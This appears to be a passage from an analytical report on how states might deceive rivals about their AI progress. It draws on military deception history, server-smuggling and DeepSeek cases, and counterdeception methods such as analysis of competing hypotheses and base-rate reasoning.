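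In 1980 a research program for the CIA collected practical lessons from past deceptions in *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. The first, Magruder's principle, which Regens and Vandepeer quote, is that it is generally easier to strengthen an opponent's existing belief than to change it with false evidence. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched his few troops back and forth in front of a much larger Union army. The Union commander, who already overestimated his enemy's numbers, put off his attack. India similarly benefited from the American assumption that its new government would not dare to test.

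Changing an enemy's belief is possible but harder. In 1943 Sicily was such an obvious target that the Allies had to persuade the Germans to expect an attack elsewhere. The British dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer and left it off the coast of Spain with false letters that suggested attacks on Greece and Sardinia. Hitler saw the intelligence report on the letters and changed his orders.

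Heuer advises a deceiver who wants to change a belief to begin with strong evidence that the target cannot ignore, and to follow it quickly with more. If weaker evidence comes first, the target may have forgotten or misread it by the time the strong evidence arrives. But Garbo's fragments supported what the Germans already believed, so he could supply them over several months.

Another maxim is that people stop noticing a gradual change. Before two German battleships sailed through the Channel in February 1942, the Germans slowly increased their jamming of British radar until the operators accepted it as normal, even though it had made the radar almost useless. Another is to save the best means of deception for when the stakes are high. MI5 followed this maxim by building up its agents' reputations for years, largely with true but harmless information, before using them to protect the landings.

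### Whaley's statistics

Whaley's *Stratagem* is the main statistical support for the idea that deception usually works. In his essay for Daniel and colleagues, Heuer counts 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception in the book, from 1914 to 1968, and calculates that deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where someone tried it. Godson and Wirtz report a lower rate, 83 percent, for a larger set of Whaley's cases. Whaley was struck by how little the victim's own experience with deception mattered. The British, who deceived Germany so well, kept believing in Hitler's plan to invade Britain for more than a year after he had cancelled it.

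These figures depend heavily on how Whaley found his cases. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he says that only six came to his attention already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint signs of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He also treated unexpectedly lopsided casualties as a clue. This method was a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it made him more likely to find those that had worked. It also weakens any conclusion from his data that deception causes surprise or saves lives.

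The effect could be large. Suppose commanders attempted 100 deceptions and half succeeded. A researcher who found 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures would have 45 successes and 5 failures, and would report a success rate of 90 percent.

Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, avoided part of this problem by randomly sampling 40 historical battles. He found deception in 30 to 53 percent of military operations, while earlier estimates exceeded 80 percent. His sample is small, and he measured how often commanders used deception rather than how often it worked. But the difference suggests that collections of famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

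The statistics also give less support to Magruder's principle than they seem to. Heuer calculates that 79 percent of the deceptions Whaley studied exploited what the target already believed. This shows that planners usually chose that method, but not that it worked better. If 91 of every 100 deceptions succeeded, at least 12 of the 21 that did not exploit an existing belief succeeded, even if all 9 failures were among them. Psychology and individual cases like Fortitude provide better evidence for the principle.

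### Conditions that favoured Fortitude

The Allies controlled nearly everything that German agents reported from Britain. They never had such control in the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept sending back rumours and observations. Daniel and colleagues say deception there was less precise and less predictable. A government hiding an AI program today might control its press and feed stories to some foreign spies, but it would struggle to find and control every spy.

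Germany could not check the agents' reports from the air, because Allied fighters kept most of its reconnaissance planes away. If Germany had been able to photograph southeast England regularly, Allied planners would have needed far more convincing dummy camps and landing craft, and some of their fictitious divisions might have been exposed. No state can keep foreign satellites away from its data centers in the same way, so a rival that heard of an enormous new AI cluster could look for the building in satellite images.

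Ultra gave the planners unusually reliable feedback on which stories the Germans accepted, so they could repair the ones that were failing. A modern government might get similar feedback by breaking into a rival's communications, but it could not count on doing so.

The planners needed the Germans to keep expecting a second landing only until the Allied armies were strong enough to break out of Normandy, which they did at the end of July. Because the deception had to last only that long, the planners could risk the reputations of agents they had protected for years. Garbo's reputation survived, and at about the time of the breakout the Germans told him that he had been awarded the Iron Cross. A state that wanted to mislead rivals about its AI program for years could not risk its best sources so freely, because it would need them again.

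## False signals about AI progress

The planners of Operation Fortitude used dummy landing craft, agents' reports, and real divisions whose destination they lied about. A government that wanted to mislead rivals about its AI program could similarly use fake hardware, public claims, and real models that it released or held back. Nobody has publicly documented a state doing all of this in one campaign. But smugglers and companies have produced many false or disputed signals about AI, though only some were meant to deceive. These signals show roughly how well each method would work.

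### Thousands of dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert its products to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

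At an illustrative price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips. Anyone who checked on the buyer would expect to see a very large number of machines. Prosecutors allege that the defendants therefore staged thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones.

The defendants allegedly set out to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff first. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the compliance team held shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, and Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that the buyer had enough data center space for its orders.

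Some of the dummies from an August 2025 audit allegedly reappeared at a US Department of Commerce inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes, according to the indictment. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

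When they announced the charges, prosecutors did not say what had first drawn their attention. The size of the orders had worried the compliance team, and the camera footage later gave investigators unusually vivid evidence. The real servers had already gone to China by the time of the inspection. It is unclear whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer, since prosecutors describe only an attempt to pass the inspection.

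Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said the alleged conduct broke its own rules, in a statement quoted in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026).

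This was a private scheme. Prosecutors say the motive was profit and do not accuse the Chinese government of directing it. Because a replica can't compute anything, the dummies could satisfy only a visitor who counted boxes and read labels. A state could do the same with more money and better security, but its replicas would have the same limitation.

The dummies made a Southeast Asian company look well supplied with chips to hide that the chips were in China. A state that wanted to exaggerate its own AI program would have to deceive analysts using satellite imagery as well as visitors. An idle data center gives off little heat, so a convincing fake would have to use about as much electricity as a real one. That electricity would still cost far less than the chips. At $60 a megawatt-hour, a steady load of 100 MW costs about $53 million a year, while 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost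 $2.5 billion.

Rivals would also ask where the chips had come from, since so few companies can make them. A bluffing state could answer that they were smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is so uncertain that a claim exceeding the true number by several hundred thousand would still fall within its range.

### Data centers stripped for DeepSeek

Instead of showing inspectors dummy servers, a smuggler could show them real ones and remove them afterwards. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained several thousand chips in roughly this way. The United States does not allow China to buy these chips, which belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Six unnamed people said that smugglers had sent the chips to data centers in countries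 that could legally buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought them into China in pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the sites had passed an inspection by companies that develop server equipment before the servers were dismantled.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and, according to Tom's Hardware, called the idea far-fetched but promised to pursue any tip. Nvidia has an obvious interest in denying the story. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that Nvidia's chief executive insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Nvidia had stopped selling to the Singaporean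 company Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for records of its sales there. But Nvidia's interest doesn't make the story true, and no public evidence has confirmed that anyone stripped a data center for DeepSeek.

There is better evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on them, probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

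Technical evidence from the models themselves followed in November. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, and faint traces of them can survive in the finished file. A GPU generates these numbers by dividing the work among many threads, or parallel streams of calculation, and the number of threads depends on the type of chip. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for the settings that best reproduce the surviving traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The researchers confirmed two of the matches on physical Blackwell chips.

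The fingerprint shows which chips probably created a model's starting values. This suggests, but does not prove, that the same chips did the training. Owen (2026) notes in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the fingerprint can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anybody broke the law. A Chinese company could have rented Blackwells in another country over the internet. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. DeepSeek's use of Blackwells therefore looks likely now, but the stripped data centers remain an allegation.

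### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that put the cost of training at $5.576 million, a figure that is now well known and disputed. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said it had used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. With that many chips, the run would have taken about 57 days.

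DeepSeek's report on V3 stated plainly that the $5.6 million figure covered only the model's final training. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, and because it was based on an hourly rental price for chips, it didn't measure what DeepSeek had spent on staff or on buying chips. But after DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through problems step by step, in January 2025, many people took $5.6 million to be the full cost of catching up with American companies. Fortune (2025) described R1 as matching its American competitors "for a fraction of the cost". Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day fall for any American company. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

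Outsiders can roughly check the V3 figure because DeepSeek released the model and described how it works. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for each piece of text, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per piece, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Chips running at 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second would need 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported slightly more, so its figure is plausible. The check isn't fully independent, since only DeepSeek knows how much text it used.

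The argument then moved to how many chips DeepSeek owned. Alexandr Wang, a proponent of MAIM, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not admit to because of export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips but thought they were a mix of types, including some that Nvidia had designed to be legal in China. It put the cost of the servers at well over a billion dollars. Neither estimate contradicts the published figure, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would mean DeepSeek benefited from research that OpenAI had paid for.

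A later disclosure makes DeepSeek's efficiency easier to believe. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, complained that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he quoted Nvidia's description of "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Such help could explain how weaker chips produced such a strong model.

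The $5.6 million figure looks accurate for the narrow set of costs it covers, but much of the world took it to cover more. James Bruce's definition of deception includes information that is "true but tailored", and a government could deliberately tailor a cost figure this way. But DeepSeek stated the exclusions itself, and there is no good evidence that it meant to mislead.

### Why R1 surprised Washington

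DeepSeek did little to hide its progress before January 2025. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published the V3 report in December. Yet senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not followed up their initial research with a warning.

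Many American officials expected export controls to hold Chinese companies back, and an analyst who judged progress by chips alone would have underestimated DeepSeek. This resembles the failure before India's 1998 nuclear tests, when few people in Washington took the governing party's public manifesto literally.

Officials may also have been less surprised than they appeared. "Professed" means only that they claimed to be surprised, and officials who had read and ignored a warning would have had good reason to sound surprised. What the intelligence agencies told them is still secret.

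### Announcements and satellite photographs

Companies that build data centers also have reasons to sound ahead of schedule, and outsiders can check their claims against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists did this for the data center in Ajman and found that its builder, Khazna, had reported the steel structures complete months before they were. The images did support Khazna's announcement on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, since one from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the outline of the site.

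Khazna also said in October 2024 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. This was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 Khazna had moved the completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026, which is 26 months after the original announcement and about normal for the industry. In November 2025 workers were still installing the roof.

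The Federation considers several explanations, including optimism, unexpected delays and a press release timed to make the project look ahead of schedule. Khazna may also have meant something different by "steel structures". None of this proves an intention to deceive. But the study suggests that anyone who buys a photograph may be able to expose a false claim about visible construction, and that official paperwork can understate what has been built, as xAI's turbine permits in Memphis did.

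Photographs are less useful for detecting exaggerated claims about what a finished site can do. The Federation reports that estimates of xAI's power use, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW. If xAI had falsely claimed 450 MW, the claim would have fallen within that range, and the cooling equipment would not have exposed it.

### What a released model proves

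A model that anybody can use is much better evidence of a developer's ability than an announcement. If outsiders see it solve a hard problem, its developer has a model at least that good. But the developer may have a better one that it hasn't released, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in autumn 2026.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a state's AI program is strong. A weak program can release only a weak model, while a strong program releases its best model half the time and a weak one otherwise. If the state releases a strong model, the rival knows that the program is strong. If it releases a weak one, the rival's estimate falls only to 25 percent, because out of every 100 such states, 80 would release a weak model and 20 of those would have strong programs. If strong programs always held back their best models, the rival's estimate would stay at 40 percent after a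 weak release.

A state can understate its AI progress more easily than it can exaggerate it. It can release an older model and say nothing about the new one, whereas exaggerating requires it to produce evidence of an ability it doesn't have.

In April 2025, outsiders quickly checked a score that Meta had used to advertise its Llama 4 Maverick model. The score came from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta noted in its announcement. About a week later, LMArena ranked the publicly released version 32nd.

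A state could claim that its best model is secret. Outsiders could not disprove this, but they would not have much reason to believe it. The state might then publish a result, such as a proof of a previously unproved conjecture, and credit it to the secret model. Outsiders could check the proof but not who wrote it. A team of good mathematicians might have done the work, perhaps with the help of a foreign model. This trick would be hard to repeat on demand, so a suspicious rival could test the claim by asking new questions and requiring answers within an hour.

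Understating progress also has drawbacks. A company that holds back its best model loses customers and prestige to competitors, so a government would probably have to order it to stay quiet, and its engineers would know why. Releasing a weaker model also gives rivals something to study. The official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove any technical indicators that it had used American chips. If DeepSeek tried, it apparently missed the traces of random numbers that Unemployment Labs later found. A developer can't be sure it has removed evidence that nobody has yet thought to look for. It can withhold the weaker model too, but then it loses the misleading signal.

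### Beliefs a deceiver could reinforce

Hitler already expected a landing at Calais, which made Fortitude's story easier to believe. Foreign governments have no single comparable belief about AI, partly because officials and companies in the same country disagree. A deceiver could exploit whichever belief suited it. The table lists some possibilities for China.

| What some Americans already believe | Signal that would reinforce it | What might contradict it |
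|---|---|---|
| American companies are safely ahead | China releases older models and keeps its best ones secret | A leak, or published results that the released models can't match |
| Export controls keep China short of chips | Chinese companies complain about shortages | Smuggling cases, or traces of banned chips in released models |
| Export controls only help China's own chip industry | Chinese companies announce impressive new chips | Independent tests of the chips, and low factory output |
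| China is about to overtake the United States | Officials hint at a secret breakthrough | Refusal to let outsiders test anything |

The complaints about chip shortages might well be true. If so, they would help a state hide its smuggled chips, because the rest of the industry really would be short of them.

Each of these beliefs also has supporters in Washington who gain from it. Nvidia's lobbyists, for example, argue that selling chips to China reduces the incentive for companies such as Huawei to develop competing ones. An announcement of a powerful new Huawei chip would help their case whether or not the chip worked as advertised. In the 1950s, the Soviet bluff helped the Air Force argue for the additional bombers it wanted. American interest groups might similarly spread a false signal about Chinese AI without China asking them to.

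DeepSeek's R1 probably made it easier for Chinese companies to exaggerate their AI progress. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were more credible after Sputnik, a real achievement. Similarly, a Chinese company that announces another low-cost breakthrough can now point to R1, which outsiders tested and found to be genuine. R1 has also made Americans quicker to suspect hidden progress, so China may now find it harder to feign weakness.

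### What feedback a deceiver would have

The Allies needed codebreakers to learn what the Germans believed, but a government trying to mislead the United States about AI could learn a fair amount about American beliefs from newspapers. Members of Congress publish letters about Chinese companies, and changes in export rules show which evidence the administration takes seriously. Investors' reaction to R1 showed in Nvidia's share price in a single day, though it reflected their views on demand for chips, not intelligence agencies' views on China.

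Officials sometimes disclose more than they need to. The official who spoke to Reuters revealed that Washington knew about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, believed they were in Inner Mongolia and was looking for technical indicators in the model. DeepSeek could have used this warning to remove evidence from its files. The American ambassador made a similar disclosure to India in 1995 when he showed Prime Minister Rao's secretary a satellite photograph.

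Officials' public remarks are uneven evidence of whether a false signal has worked. They show what officials want the public to hear, which may differ from what their agencies have concluded, and an official could even plant a remark to see how the other side reacts. The Super Micro defendants, by contrast, could see at once whether a shipment hold had been lifted. A deceiver in Beijing might wait months for a new export rule and still not know whether its false signal had caused it. A government trying to mislead China would have less evidence, because Chinese officials argue about rivals' AI progress mostly in private.

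### AI-written disinformation

Arnold suggests that disinformation about AI progress might be especially effective if advanced AI designed and coordinated it. AI can write convincing press releases, memos and leases at almost no cost, and it could also help keep a long cover story consistent.

But a shortage of writers has seldom limited strategic deception. Garbo and one MI5 officer ran an invented network by themselves, and it worked because the Germans had no good way to check it. A rival today would check a forged memo about a huge new cluster against satellite photographs and chip shipments, and better writing would not make up for a missing building. Even in the Super Micro case, the false leases needed a warehouse full of replicas to back them up.

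AI-written text could do more to confuse rivals than to convince them. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the CIA had heard so many wild stories from Cuba that it ignored some true ones. A government could now produce thousands of contradictory leaks about its AI laboratories, each with plausible technical detail, so that a real whistleblower's report would look like another fake. Analysts can also use AI to sort through the leaks, but they often have no photographs to help them check claims about algorithms or unreleased models.

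## How analysts detect deception

Analysts who can't check a leaked report against a photograph can compare it with other evidence, and even a photograph may need checking. In 1990 a fire seemed to have put a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta out of action, and American intelligence agencies reported it as real. Bruce recounts how, that March, a CIA analyst who had just taken a course on deception re-examined the evidence and found that Libya had staged the fire. Libya had painted on the burn marks, burned tyres to make the smoke, and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was intact and still producing weapons.

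The course was part of an American effort in counterdeception, the methods analysts use to detect deception and correct for it. The Rabta finding was controversial within the agencies because it also exposed the analysts who had believed the fire was real.

### Details that do not fit

Analysts often discover a deception through an incongruity, a detail that doesn't fit the accepted explanation. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes how analysts miss the significance of such details. They may fail to notice an odd reading, or blame it on a faulty sensor or a gap in coverage. If they do take it seriously, they may still fail to connect it with deception or to ask how a deception would serve the rival's larger aims.

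Reginald Jones found that forgeries were easier to catch with several independent methods. He also advised analysts to check how much a set of measurements varies, since a forger may get the average right and the variation wrong. For example, a fake data center might use electric heaters to imitate a training run's power use. But Meta's Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, so a power record that never dipped would look suspicious.

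Jones's other suggestion was to provoke the rival into supplying more evidence. American codebreakers did this in May 1942, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had the Midway base send a message the Japanese could read, reporting that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon sent a message reporting that AF was short of water.

Most oddities in intelligence reports and imagery have nothing to do with deception by a rival state. An informant may invent a story for more money or because the rival's intelligence service controls him, and a single report looks the same either way. Similarly, fog hides a building as well as a smokescreen does. Stech and Elsässer suggest looking for a pattern, because ordinary faults are scattered, while a coordinated deception should consistently affect many sensors and sources over time.

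The advice to suspect reports that agree with one another is hard to apply because true reports also agree. An analyst could treat disagreement between sources as a sign of clumsy deception and agreement as a sign of skilful deception, and so find deception everywhere. To avoid this, analysts need to know what the evidence normally looks like when nobody is deceiving them. They had decades to learn this about Soviet missile bases, but the largest AI data centers are only a few years old.

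### Who controls each source

Analysts can also ask whether the suspected state could have shaped what a source reports. A government can control its own press and statistics and what visitors see, but it has much less control over a foreign chipmaker's sales records or the heat from a cooling plant. A rival testing a released model chooses the questions, but the state has chosen which model to release.

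Having several sources helps much less if the same cover story can fool them all. Suppose a rival watches an AI program through four sources, each with a 40 percent chance of exposing it in a year. If the sources are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, so the chance of exposure is 87 percent.

Suppose the program has a cover story that defeats all four channels half the time. When the story fails, each channel has an 80 percent chance of exposing the program. Each channel still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one exposes the program falls to 50 percent.

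| What the rival is watching | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| One channel | 40% |
| Four independent channels | 87% |
| Four channels that one cover story can fool | 50% |
| The same four, plus an independent fifth | 70% |

Adding one independent channel raises the chance of exposure by 20 percentage points, while adding three channels that share a weakness raises it by only 10. Before D-Day, for example, the Germans had many reports from Britain, but the reports shared a weakness because MI5 controlled the agents who sent them.

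Heuer expects that an analyst who has believed a double agent will go on believing some of what the agent said, even after learning that the agent was under enemy control. He draws on an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The researchers told some of them that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their actual performance. Even after the researchers admitted this, people kept much of their false impression of their own ability. Heuer suggests setting aside earlier judgments and rethinking the problem from scratch, but he knew of no experiment showing that people can do this.

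### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The Rabta analyst used a method of Heuer's called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer designed it because people tend to ask only whether new evidence fits the explanation they already favour, and overlook that it may fit others equally well. In ACH, analysts list the plausible explanations, which may include deception, and mark whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each one. They favour the explanation with the fewest conflicts. They also check how far the conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and list future observations that would change it.

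Suppose satellites photograph a new building with a large cooling plant outside a provincial city. The owner says it is a commercial cloud data center. An analyst considers four explanations.

| Evidence | Commercial data center | Military records center | Secret AI training site | Empty shell built to impress rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cooling plant | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Soldiers guard the road | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
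| Nobody can find a customer | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The cooling plant gives off heat day and night | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| An informant says six leading AI researchers work there | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |

The cooling plant first drew attention to the building, but it fits every explanation, so it can't help the analyst choose between them. No evidence conflicts with the explanation that the building is a secret training site, so analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) favours it. Without the informant's report, however, that explanation would tie with the military records center. The conclusion therefore depends on one person, and the analyst needs to find out who controls him, because a government that wanted to seem ahead in AI might have sent him.

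The conclusion also depends on which explanations the analyst considers. If the analyst had considered only two, the owner's story and a secret training site, the soldiers and the missing customers would have seemed to settle the question.

Stech and Elsässer think that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive, because it doesn't account for how common each explanation is or how often the same evidence appears when an explanation is false. In their example, krypton gas can be a sign of nuclear work, but companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks, and a state might release some on purpose to frighten its neighbours. They therefore ask analysts to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

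This can change the answer in the example. Suppose the country has ten military records centers for every secret training site. Analysts would hear a report like the informant's for 80 percent of training sites and, because of mistakes and invented stories, for 10 percent of records centers. Among 10 training sites and 100 records centers, they would hear 8 true reports and 10 false ones. The building would have a 44 percent chance of being a training site, so it would still be slightly more likely to be a records center. If informants often sold invented stories, and analysts heard false reports for 40 percent of records centers, the chance would fall to 17 percent.

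### Tests of the method

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls ACH "proven", but the experimental evidence is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it. All 50 analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence about him, such as the language he spoke, and information on how common each trait was in each tribe.

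Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the most probable tribe, as did eight of the 24 others whose answers the researchers could score. The ACH group was more likely to identify all the relevant evidence and to consider which pieces helped to distinguish between the tribes. But only three analysts in the ACH group took account of the tribes' different sizes, compared with 13 in the other group. Stech and Elsässer had pointed out this weakness. Nine analysts in the ACH group also reached a conclusion inconsistent with their own analysis.

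The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the analysts had little practice with ACH. They also had no deception to detect, because they were told that a truth serum had made the prisoner's answers accurate. Dhami and colleagues also review an earlier experiment with 24 people, in which ACH made novices less inclined to favour their first guess but did not help experienced analysts.

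Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may still be useful as a checklist, since it makes analysts write down explanations they might otherwise forget. The Rabta case suggests it can sometimes expose a deception, but one success is little evidence of how often it works. Nobody seems to have shown that the method makes analysts more accurate.

### One building among 30,000

False alarms are also a problem when a rival searches a whole country for a hidden data center. Suppose the country has 30,000 buildings large enough to hold one, and one of them contains a secret AI cluster. The rival's software always flags the real site in satellite photographs, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. This produces about 300 false alarms, so a flagged building has only about a 1 in 300 chance of being the hidden site. The software would produce about as many alarms if there were no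 hidden site, so the rival can't tell from the number of alarms whether one exists.

A second check can shorten the list if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a check of electricity records wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the 300 remaining false alarms, three would be left. But both checks could easily flag a cryptocurrency mine, because it uses a lot of power and needs cooling equipment. If the second check cleared only 70 percent of the false alarms, 90 would remain. Each extra check also adds a chance of missing the real site. If three independent checks each had a 90 percent chance of detecting it, the chance that all three would detect it is only 73 percent.

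Starting with a lead is usually better. If customs records or an informant narrowed the search to 300 buildings in one province, the original software would produce only about three false alarms. The rival could then closely watch the few buildings it flagged.

### Seeing deception that is not there

Looking harder for deception can make analysts less accurate. Heuer reports that Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy's detailed military plans came to light before an attack. The side that obtained the plans believed all five forged sets and rejected four of the five genuine sets as forgeries. The analysts were right in only one of the ten cases and would probably have done better by guessing at random. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and historians may have remembered the most embarrassing ones.

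In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence thought Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a trick to cover preparations for an attack. Sadat did visit, and Egypt and Israel later made peace.

Heuer argues that analysts are drawn to deception as an explanation because people tend to see other governments' actions as planned, even when they result from accidents or bureaucratic confusion. Analysts can also fit almost any evidence to a theory of deception, including evidence against it. Heuer recommends that they work out what a suspected plan would produce, how likely they would be to observe it, and what they should conclude if they don't. This is difficult even for specialists. In one experiment, experts who were shown a diagram of the ways a complex system could fail didn't notice that important branches were missing.

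In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had continued its programs to develop weapons of mass destruction. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) says the agencies took account of Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, his earlier denial and deception, and his repeated obstruction of United Nations inspectors. These were good reasons for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program before 1991. But inspectors returned in late 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding the suspected stockpiles. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no active programs. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had tended to attribute the lack of evidence to Iraqi deception.

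A failed search should make a hidden program seem less likely, even if the program would be very hard to find. Suppose analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that a program exists, and that inspectors would have a 10 percent chance of finding it if it did. If the inspectors find nothing, the estimate should fall to 57 percent. Skilful concealment can explain why the estimate falls so little, but it can't turn a failed search into evidence that the program exists.

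Similar reasoning appears in speculation about China. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* describes a 1,500-acre complex under construction about 20 miles southwest of Beijing that will be about ten times the size of the Pentagon. Military experts expect it to replace China's existing military command center in the Western Hills. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests it could also hide an enormous AI data center. The military purpose would justify the heavy security, there are signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

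Webster acknowledges that a preliminary search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, but adds that China's leaders would try to conceal any evidence. They would, but a search would also find nothing if the complex were only a command center. The guards, size and underground work fit a command center just as well. A very large power supply or cooling plant would be better evidence of AI computing, though a command center also needs some power and cooling. Webster presents AI computing at the complex only as a possibility, and for now there is little reason to think it likely.

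### The rise and decline of American counterdeception

The CIA also once suspected deception where it later found none. In 1964 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet security service, defected to the United States. Some CIA officers believed that Moscow had sent him as part of a master plot. The agency imprisoned him for more than three years before it accepted that he was genuine. According to Bruce, the episode left many CIA officers hostile to any new search for Soviet deception.

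William Casey, who became CIA director in 1981, was fascinated by deception and had strong support from President Reagan. In 1983 Reagan ordered the intelligence agencies to train and assign people to study Soviet camouflage, concealment and deception. By then the CIA had a group of fewer than ten analysts for this work. In 1985 it began a seven-day course, and the agencies produced their first joint estimate of Soviet deception in nearly 30 years.

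Many officials still doubted that this work was worthwhile. Bruce describes a 1984 conference of about 75 officials and experts, whom he sorted into "believers", "non-believers" and "agnostics". They disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever attempted strategic deception against the United States, and few changed their minds.

Casey left in January 1987, and the CIA soon broke up the group. James Woolsey revived the effort after becoming director in 1993. He said that failing to teach analysts about deception was like having a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. In 1998 the agencies completed a study of denial and deception by several rival states, and in 2000 they agreed on a common strategy for countering it. A graduate program that began in 2002 trained more than 750 people before it closed in 2015.

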